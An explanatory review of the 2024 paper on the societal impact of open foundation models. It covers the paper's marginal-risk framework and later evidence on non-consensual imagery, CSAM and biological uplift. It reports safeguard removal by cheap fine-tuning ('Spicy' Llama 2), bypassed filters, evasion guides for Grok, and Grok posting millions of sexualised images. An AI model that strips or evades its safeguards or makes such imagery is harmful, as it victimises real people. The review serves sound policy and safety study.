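# "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., ICML 2024)

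## The paper and the open-weights question it addressed

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* is a 2024 position paper about AI models that anyone can download. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues ask how much danger these models add beyond that already posed by web search, older software and other companies' AI services. They call this added danger marginal risk, propose a six-step method for estimating it, and conclude that for most kinds of deliberate misuse, nobody yet had enough evidence to say how large it was.

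"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" does not conclude that open models are safe. As of early 2024, it judged the added risk to be already considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, and low for automated searches for software flaws. It also credited open models with benefits, but qualified nearly all of them.

### Open and closed models

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model outputs for any given input. Anyone with the weights, some fairly ordinary code and a powerful enough computer can run the model. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" calls a model open if its weights are widely available, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Others call such models "open-weight".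 All other models count as closed, and people mostly use them through the developer's website or programming interface.

The line between open and closed models is less clear in practice. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) described a gradient of release as of that year. Google DeepMind kept its Flamingo model entirely in-house. The public could chat with Inflection's Pi on a website, and programmers could send requests to OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, or train it further to change its behaviour, but on OpenAI's servers. Meta released the weights of Llama 2. BigScience published weights, code and data for BLOOM with restrictions on use, and EleutherAI did the same for GPT-NeoX without restrictions.

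Open models in this sense also differ somewhat from open-source software. They are built from data as well as code, and their licences often include restrictions that the standard definition of open source forbids. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for instance, restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" draws the line between open and closed models at the release of weights because that is where the developer loses control. A blog post of the same title, by Kapoor, Bommasani and three co-authors, says that releasing weights is irreversible. A company can, at least in theory, restrict or block access to a closed model when something goes wrong, but it cannot reach copies of published weights on other people's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua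 Bengio, adds that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which hinders casual wrongdoers, but no one can recall the existing copies or make their owners install a corrected version.

### From GPT-2 to the executive order

The argument over release goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of four language models. The company worried about mass-produced disinformation, so it published the smallest model first and the largest only in November. It found no evidence of misuse along the way. (OpenAI then kept the weights of its language models to itself until August 2025.)

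Stable Diffusion made the worry about open weights concrete. Stability AI released this text-to-image model in August 2022 with filters against sexual content, but users bypassed the filters because they had the weights. Pornography made with offshoots of the model spread quickly, some of it resembling real people without their consent. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, but the weights soon leaked. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to object to how Meta had handled the release.

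By the autumn of 2023, governments were drafting rules for AI. In October, President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI that required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. EU negotiators were settling an AI Act that seemed likely to exempt open models trained with less than a certain amount of computation. The Partnership on AI, which publishes guidance for AI developers, advised against open release of the most capable models.

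The Stanford brief that set out the gradient of release appeared during this period, in December 2023. Nine of its ten authors later co-wrote the 2024 paper, whose central demand was already in the brief. Bommasani and colleagues wanted policymakers to ask how much open models increase risk relative to closed models or existing technology such as search engines, and they found the evidence on that question limited. They made an exception for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, where the harm was better documented. Even there, they thought the proposed licensing scheme was a poor fit because it would cover models that take enormous computing power to train and miss the image generators responsible, which take far less. They also warned that making developers liable for whatever users generate would hurt open developers most, because their users can change the model.

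### Authors and publication

The paper grew out of a workshop in September 2023 and appeared in February 2024, about a week after NTIA published more than 50 questions for public comment. NTIA's call cited the December brief, so Kapoor, Bommasani and their coauthors knew they were writing for an agency that was paying attention.

The paper has 25 authors from 16 organisations. Stanford CRFM's project page for the paper (2024) lists Princeton (Kapoor's affiliation), Stanford (Bommasani's), MIT, Georgetown and other universities. It also lists Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla AI, and civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Open Source Initiative. Some of these organisations have a stake in the paper's conclusions, because Meta and EleutherAI release open models and Hugging Face runs the site from which most people download them. According to the page,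 the views are the authors' own and not necessarily their employers'. Readers may still want to consider these affiliations when weighing the policy recommendations, though perhaps less so when judging the method, which anyone can apply and which can give unwelcome results.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, accepted the paper for a talk on 23 July 2024, the same month NTIA delivered its report. It was one of four papers in the session *Oral 2B Positions on AI Opportunities and Risks for Society*. In the talk just before it, a different group argued for responsible open-sourcing in the near and medium term. The conference version adds "Position" to the start of the paper's title. Its abstract uses Llama 3 as an example instead of the February preprint's Llama 2. It also slightly softens the preprint's claim that the distinctive properties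 of open models "lead to" both benefits and risks, changing "lead to" to "mediate". The wording of the abstract's assessment of the evidence is unchanged.

### Five properties of open models

Both the benefits and the risks, on the authors' account, come from five things that set open models apart.

**Broader access** means that anyone can obtain the model. The developer may attach a licence that rules out certain users or uses, but it is hard to enforce and malicious users can ignore it.

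**Greater customizability.** People who have the weights can fine-tune the model on their own data, compress it to run on a smaller machine, or study how it works internally. Customers of a closed model can make only the adjustments its developer offers. Customization can also be used for harm. The paper cites a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to undo a model's safety training.

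Open models allow local adaptation and inference, which means users can fine-tune a model and run it on hardware they choose. A hospital could use one to process patient records without sending them to an outside company.

**Inability to rescind access.** As described above, a developer cannot revoke access to a model's weights after releasing them, even if it later discovers that the model can do something dangerous that nobody had tested for.

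The developer of an open model cannot monitor or moderate its use on other people's machines, whereas the developer of a closed model can watch incoming requests, refuse some and close accounts. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" qualifies this contrast by noting that people also get past the safeguards on closed models.

All five properties result from publishing the model's weights. A developer can't let researchers study a model in private and also monitor what they do with it. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" therefore considers benefits and risks together. For the same reason, a rule requiring developers to control downstream use would come close to banning open models.

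### The benefits and their caveats

The first benefit is that more people can decide what a model may say or do. The developer of a closed model decides this alone. The paper compares these companies' position to that of social media platforms, whose rules shape a good deal of public life. Broader access and customizability let other people set different limits for their own settings. The paper attaches no caveat to this benefit, but an obvious one is that people who want no limits at all can also change them.

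Open models can also support innovation, because developers can fine-tune them on sensitive or proprietary data without handing it over and can improve them for languages that the original developer neglected. However, open developers generally do not see the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve their models. Heavy customization also spreads usage over many variants, which weakens economies of scale. The paper mentions techniques for merging models as a possible way to recover some of this loss. It adds that capability and a good programming interface may matter to an application builder as much as openness does.

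The scientific case for open weights is strong. Researchers need weights to study a model's internal workings and for much work on security. One of the paper's examples is a method by Zou and colleagues (2023) for finding attacks on open models that also work on closed ones. Weights also help with reproducibility, because closed developers regularly retire models, and nobody can repeat an experiment on a retired model. But some questions require the training data as well. Researchers need it to learn whether a model amplifies biases in the data, or whether the model was trained on the questions used to test it, which would make its score mean little. BigScience's BLOOM and EleutherAI's Pythia came with their training data, but most open models did not.

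Open weights likewise improve transparency only in part. Outside auditors and journalists can examine a model when they have its weights, and developers of major open models scored about 20 percentage points higher, on average, than developers of closed ones on a 2023 transparency index that several of the paper's authors had helped build. But no one can determine with certainty from the weights alone where the data came from, who labelled it and on what terms, or how much energy training took, and the weights don't show at all how the model's use affects people. This caveat has held up well. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

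The last benefit combines two separate ones, less monoculture and less market concentration. A monoculture arises when many applications depend on one model, so that a single fault affects all of them. The paper compares this to Meltdown and Spectre, the processor flaws that exposed a large share of the world's computers in 2018 because so many used similar chips. If users customize their models, the applications may fail in more varied ways. Open weights may also reduce market concentration, since a firm can build a product without depending on a rival's service. The paper limits this claim to the later parts of the supply chain. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which the paper prices at roughly $6 million at February 2024 cloud rates, so few newcomers could make such a model from scratch. Open models also do not reduce a few companies' control over chips.

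Figures from 2026 cast some doubt on the monoculture point. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that 69% of the new adaptations uploaded to Hugging Face in February 2026 built on a single family, Alibaba's Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024. Use is more spread out. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, found that by late 2025 no single open model handled more than a quarter of the text going to open models. So openness has sustained several suppliers, but it hasn't prevented most customization from starting with the same model family.

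### How much of this anyone has measured

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* describes the size of the economic benefits as "largely undocumented". Many of the benefits depend on open models widening choice and lowering costs, and if people pick models mainly on quality, openness may contribute less than its advocates suppose. The paper therefore asks competition regulators to measure the benefits, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had begun to do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, still described specific studies of their economic impact as limited.

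One of the better attempts is by Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, whose results Eastwood summarizes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* They tracked OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models cost 87% less to run than closed ones and reached about 90% of their performance, yet they handled only about a fifth of the tokens (the word-sized pieces of text that models read and write) and brought in about 4% of the revenue. Nagle and Yue estimate that better choices could save users about $25 billion a year. That figure excludes the cost of switching, and users had not yet realized most of those savings.

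Usage has changed a lot since then. The cloud company Vercel also runs a service, AI Gateway, that routes developers' requests to competing models. Open models processed 56% of all tokens on it in August 2026, a majority for the first time, according to Kitson (2026), *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. But developers who use such gateways are the most inclined to compare alternatives, and Nagle and Yue estimate that the gateway OpenRouter accounts for only around 1% of world spending on running models. In a Mozilla survey, more developers used open models than closed ones (79% against 71%), but open models reached a working product less often, by 12 percentage points. Nathan Lambert, who keeps a public dashboard of such figures, wrote in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026) that every available measurement of adoption is still "incredibly imprecise".

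## How the marginal-risk framework works

Kapoor and colleagues measure marginal risk, the danger that releasing an open model adds, against a baseline. The baseline may be older technology, the closed models available at the time, or another reference point that the analyst states. They count only deliberate misuse. Two people who agree that an open language model gives accurate answers about a dangerous virus may still disagree about whether it adds risk if only one of them has found the same facts on Wikipedia.

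The method comes from threat modelling, a routine practice in computer security. Before engineers decide what to fix, they write down who might attack a system, how, and what defences already exist. Kapoor and colleagues adapted this into six steps. The steps produce a judgement such as "low" or "considerable" rather than a number, along with written reasons that other people can check.

### The six steps

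The analyst starts with threat identification, which means naming one misuse vector (a specific kind of deliberate harm) and describing who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. Spear phishing, in which a scammer tailors an email to one victim, is a misuse vector, but "cyber risk" is too broad. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers who discuss cyber risk often lump together different threats, such as finding software flaws and writing malware. Evidence about one threat then ends up supporting conclusions about another.

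The next step is to assess existing risk, meaning how much of the harm occurs without open models. Scammers, for example, wrote personalised emails long before language models could. An analyst who skips this step will blame the model for every scam it helps with, including scams that would have happened without it.

The analyst then describes existing defences, which may be technical, like the phishing filters in email services and operating systems, or legal, like the laws against distributing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A good filter catches a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, so ignoring filters makes the threat look bigger than it is. But an analyst who ignores defences also won't notice when they are close to failing.

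The analyst then assesses the evidence of marginal risk. Some open models only duplicate what people can find elsewhere, and some create problems that existing defences already handle. An open model is more worrying if it makes a new harm possible or produces so much of an old one that defenders can't keep up. The analyst can also compare open release with a more restricted release, such as offering the same model through the developer's own service. For this comparison, Kapoor and colleagues want evidence that the service's safeguards work, because users get around those too. An analyst who skips this step can easily mistake a demonstration that a model can do something harmful for evidence that harm has increased.

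Defenders also adapt, so the analyst has to judge how easy it is to defend against new risks. Models may help with defence, for instance by detecting disinformation or by improving fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs to expose its flaws. An analyst who skips this step can mistake a temporary gap in the defences for a permanent one.

The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve, how cheap they will become to run, and how quickly attackers will adopt them. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether two analysts disagree about current facts or about the future, or when an assessment has gone out of date.

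### A worked case: non-consensual intimate imagery

Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to two threats: automated searches for software flaws, and digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), or sexual images of real people made without their consent.

According to the paper, such images are typically made by individuals or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who target acquaintances as well as public figures. Before open models, people had long used Photoshop for this, face-swapping software became popular in the 2010s, and users of a single Telegram bot made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Existing defences were weak because the software ran on ordinary computers and had already spread widely. Platforms were left to remove the images afterwards, with some help from Stop NCII, a non-profit that coordinates takedowns.

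Open models still increased the risk. A user can fine-tune an image model on photographs of a specific person, and once that user shares the fine-tuned model, people with no editing skill can make new pictures of the victim. Developers of closed image models can enforce guardrails against this, but users of open models can easily get around them. Kapoor and colleagues could also cite real incidents, which they could not do for automated detection of software vulnerabilities.

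Kapoor, Bommasani et al. thought it would be difficult to defend against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Many image models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, and no one can recall the copies, so they thought it generally infeasible to stop the models from spreading, but they thought it feasible and warranted to crack down on models adapted for making NCII and on the images themselves. They doubted how much new laws would achieve, since the images also travel through anonymous or encrypted channels. They also expected people to keep misusing the models already in circulation even if later ones had robust safeguards.

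"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" compares open image models with older tools such as Photoshop and with closed image generators, and concludes that they pose "considerable marginal risk at present". Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the comparison with older tools but complicates the one with closed generators.

### What people have done with open models since

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants that depict particular people, most of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of these variants, 96% targeted women, and many showed signs of being intended for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Making a variant took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

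By 2026, a single photograph of someone was enough to make pornography depicting them. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users post someone's picture and ask others to turn it into pornography. They identified 24,105 such images and videos. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4% of the fully synthetic images, and Wan, an open video model from Alibaba, for 66.5% of the videos. These shares are approximate because they rely on a commercial detector's estimate of the source model.

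Of the 4chan items, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, which Cui and colleagues contrast with 4.7% in earlier research. The choice of forum probably explains part of the difference, because prominent earlier research had studied MrDeepFakes, a site that allowed only celebrities as targets.

In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) called DeepFaceLab, an older face-swapping program, the most popular generator of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Some of the harm would therefore continue without open foundation models, though face-swapping takes more skill.

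Of the 2024 judgements, the one about cracking down on adapted models has held up least well. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that users then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. Cui and colleagues studied the archive site that supplied nearly all the pornographic models shared on the 4chan board. They found that hosts had deleted 63% of the models there from their original site at least once, but all of those remained downloadable. Takedowns still make models harder to find, but they seldom eliminate them.

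Developers may have more influence than the 2024 analysis implied. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1 on web images that included pornography, then filtered such images out for version 2. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 variants of version 1 with a sexual tag and only 186 of version 2. Part of the difference arose because few people adapted version 2 for any purpose. The ratio of sexual to other variants fell much less, from 0.49 to 0.20. But some users wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual images. Filtering does not always work so well, or developers do not always do it thoroughly. Alibaba also reported filtering Wan's training data, in a single sentence of its technical report.

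### When a closed service produced the images

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a closed image generator from 2022, fits the comparison Kapoor and colleagues drew. OpenAI filtered its training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, and suspended suspicious accounts. Some researchers got past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make non-consensual intimate imagery at scale.

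Grok does not fit. This chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the company's own servers and answers requests on the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to undress people in photographs. It posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. Extrapolating from a random sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated a total of just over three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

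The Center's count includes pictures of people in swimwear and underwear, so many of the images were milder than the material on 4chan. But there were far more of them than there was material on any specialist site. MrDeepFakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week X said no one could prompt Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing any more. These limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes were still accessible on Grok.com and guides to evading the restrictions were circulating, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which summarises a Wired investigation.

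With a hosted service, regulators at least know whom to pursue. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, xAI's current owner, in November 2026. They allege that the company deliberately weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The European Commission is also investigating X. EU law required X to assess the risks of its services every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

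The marginal risk of an open image model depends heavily on which closed service is the baseline. It is large compared with DALL-E 2 as OpenAI ran it. But in the first week of January 2026, an open model probably added little for someone who wanted a quick sexualised picture of an acquaintance, because Grok would make one on request. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer. The more lasting difference is that misuse of closed models is easier to defend against, because X cut the number of such images once it chose to, and no one can do the same for Stable Diffusion.

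No one has measured how many victims were targeted with each kind of model. In a survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% of more than 16,000 people in ten countries said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Victims usually cannot tell which software the person used.

The EU added a legal defence on 2 December 2026, when its ban on nudification apps took effect (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban prohibits marketing or using AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification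 apps takes effect*, 2026). Those suit a hosted service better than an open model, whose users can remove its safeguards (Casper, O'Brien et al., *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). It is hard to see what an open developer could do to comply, beyond filtering the training data and making fine-tuning more laborious. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began, though that is too soon to judge the ban.

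### Seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to review earlier research. They chose one study for each of seven misuse vectors that people had associated with open models. Each study had to analyse the vector and discuss openness, but did not have to compare open models with anything else. They then scored whether each study addressed each step clearly, partly or not at all.

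The studies were Hazell (2023) on spear phishing, Seger and colleagues (2023) on cyberattacks, Musser (2023) on disinformation, Gopal and colleagues (2023) on biological weapons, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) on voice-cloning scams, Lakatos (2023) on NCII, and Thiel and colleagues (2023) on CSAM.

| Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
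|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | absent |
| Seger and colleagues | partial | absent | partial | absent | partial | absent |
| Musser | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | clear |
| Gopal and colleagues | clear | absent | partial | absent | absent | absent |
| Ovadya and Whittlestone | clear | partial | partial | partial | partial | clear |
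| Lakatos | clear | partial | absent | partial | partial | absent |
| Thiel and colleagues | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Nearly all named their threat clearly, but only Thiel and colleagues clearly addressed any of the four steps between identifying the threat and stating the assumptions. Musser, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. He did not examine whether the propaganda works or the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably much larger than the cost of writing it.

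Thiel and colleagues first measured the problem and found that less than 1% of the CSAM on the forums they studied was photorealistic and computer-generated. They then described existing defences, including the lists of digital fingerprints that platforms use to recognise known images. They explained that open models add to the risk because offenders can train a model on pictures of an abused child, victimising that child again, or claim that real photographs are synthetic. Moderators and police also have to search through more lifelike fakes to find children in real danger. Thiel and colleagues traced most of the synthetic material to Stable Diffusion and noted that users had disabled its watermarking. They also discussed the shortcomings of several possible defences and the unsettled legal status of synthetic images.

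Their concern about growth proved justified. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. Kamachee and colleagues cite the Internet Watch Foundation, which reported discovering 26,362% more photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024. The increase is clear, though a percentage that large implies a very small starting number.

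A study with an incomplete score can still be correct. Hazell may be right that language models write convincing phishing emails cheaply, but the study contains little on how well email filters stop them, so it can't establish whether open models have increased fraud. Lakatos's study was also incomplete, yet after filling in the missing steps themselves, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models for NCII to be considerable. They scored only one study per misuse vector, so the scores are weak evidence of what the rest of the literature had established by early 2024.

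### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it provides no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits or to account for what is lost by withholding a model. A developer who finds considerable marginal risk still has to decide whether the model is useful enough to justify it, and one who finds low risk might still decide against release if the benefits are negligible. Because the framework sets no threshold for release, two developers could agree on every step and still make different decisions.

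The marginal-risk framework covers only known risks, because an analyst has to name a threat before assessing it. This limitation matters more for open models than for closed ones, because releasing a model's weights is irreversible. As a precaution, Casper and colleagues suggest a staged release, in which developers first give partial access, watch for unexpected uses, and adjust their plans before publishing the weights.

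Another limit is that working through the six steps can show a developer whose help is needed, but does not secure that help. For example, the developer of an open image model would need social media companies and sites like Civitai to help reduce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A developer who relies on other companies to remove harmful variants should therefore ask whether they have agreed to do so and how quickly they act.

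In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues exclude scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control from humans, calling them speculative. The exclusion follows from their focus on intentional misuse, since threat identification requires a malicious person or group and a takeover might not involve one. A finding of low marginal risk therefore does not cover these scenarios, and a developer who takes them seriously would have to test separately how the model behaves when no one is trying to misuse it.

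## What the paper said about biological and cyber risk, and the evidence since

Kapoor and colleagues found that the research was too limited to show how much open models added to the risk from biological weapons. They did their own analysis of automated searches for software flaws and judged the added risk low. Both judgments relied on evidence about 2023 models.

### The claim about pandemic viruses

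Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues argued in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) that publishing weights could eventually put pandemic viruses within reach of many more people. Several of them worked at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of new biotechnology. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to play bioterrorists trying to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. That virus killed 50 to 100 million people but would probably not spread far today, because people have some immunity to its modern descendants.

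Participants questioned two versions of Llama 2. One still had Meta's safety training. Developers had removed that training from the other, nicknamed "Spicy", by fine-tuning it for about $200. Participants were supposed to say openly that they meant to kill people, and 11 of the 17 did so consistently. Gopal and colleagues reasoned that a future model with near-perfect safeguards would refuse any request that served such a purpose, so a 2023 model's response to an openly malicious request would roughly indicate how the future model would behave.

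The ordinary version refused almost every time, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, no participant had all the necessary information, though one came very close. Several learned that the project would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. Invented facts and citations wasted a lot of their time. Gopal and colleagues expected later models to make fewer such errors. They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were, and they proposed making developers liable for very costly misuse.

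A colleague at SecureBio, jefftk (2023), in *Public Weights?*, liked much of the paper but thought it was weakened by the lack of a settled message. The experiment shows that people can cheaply remove a model's refusals once they have its weights. It gives much less reason to think that the model's help was worth having, because nobody attempted the task with a search engine alone. This was Kapoor and colleagues' main objection, and Gopal and colleagues had written that public sources contained enough information to map several feasible routes.

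Kapoor and colleagues also criticized Gopal and colleagues for treating closed models as the safe alternative without testing whether users could get round the models' safeguards. They said Gopal and colleagues mentioned some obstacles to an attack, such as existing immunity and the limited number of trained people, but left out controls on buying raw materials and on benchtop machines that make DNA. They also said Gopal and colleagues offered no evidence that liability or insurance would work against well-resourced attackers. Finally, they said Gopal and colleagues did not examine how far information on the internet could help the same attackers, which would lower the marginal risk, or whether fine-tuning could already make a model useful for creating new pathogens, which would raise it.

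### Two early trials

In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues cited two trials that did have an internet-only control group. In one, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave teams of three up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Experts rated each plan's biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale, and the researchers combined the ratings into a single score. Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

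OpenAI reported a larger trial in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which Kapoor and colleagues cite as Patwardhan et al. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students researched five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher for accuracy and 0.41 higher for completeness. None of these differences was statistically significant.

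Kapoor and colleagues summarised the two trials as finding that language models do not significantly increase access to the information such attacks require. That summary is statistically accurate but supports very little. Mouton and colleagues found that who was on a team mattered more than whether the team had a model, and one side of their comparison had only four teams, so they could easily have missed a real effect. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects, and interpreted its results as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts somewhat. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either result as conclusive. At most, the trials showed that the models of 2023 did not transform planning on paper. Mouton and colleagues said they did not measure how far those models were from being useful.

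The RAND result is also weak evidence about open models. One of the study's two models refused so many detailed questions that the teams went back to ordinary searching, but someone with an open model can remove the refusals. OpenAI gave only its experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. They gained more than the students, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

Kapoor and colleagues also wrote in the footnote that information might not be the main barrier to a biological attack, and that stronger interventions might lie further downstream. This second point has held up better than the first, although neither trial could test it because no participants did laboratory work.

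### Knowledge tests and laboratory work since

Newer models help novices a great deal on written and computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biological experience difficult problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert results. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not using them to their full potential.

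The research group Active Site got quite different results in a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). For eight weeks, 153 novices worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Of these, 76 had only the internet, while 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous questions switched off. Four of the people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of those without (6.6%).

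So few people finished that this comparison alone could not rule out a moderate benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The estimated benefit is still much smaller than the fourfold gain on written problems. In reflections on this gap published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a co-author noted that before the trial, o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

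One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. If so, the gap should persist as models improve. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had frequently given wrong advice and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Part of the apparent barrier was therefore a shortcoming of mid-2025 models. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience. More accurate advice may not lead novices to succeed in the laboratory, however, and another trial would be needed to measure how much difference the newer models make.

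Expert opinion has shifted more than the laboratory evidence. A year after its null result, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. UK AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

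Hong and colleagues tested only closed models, and the main models in the trial by Zhang and colleagues were also closed. How these results apply to open models depends mostly on how long open models take to catch up, which Casper and colleagues put at 6 to 12 months, based on estimates from 2024 and 2025. By that estimate, open models reached the level of those used in the Active Site trial by about the middle of 2026.

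The trials also provide evidence about the closed models' safeguards, which Gopal and colleagues had not tested. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Monitoring may be more effective than refusals. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). The developer of an open model would have had no way to notice them.

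### OpenAI's study of its own open models

The most careful attempt to measure how much one open model adds to these risks came from OpenAI, before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company's researchers tested the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, both as released and after fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch.

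They compared the biology version with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse requests. This version of o3 stood in for what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
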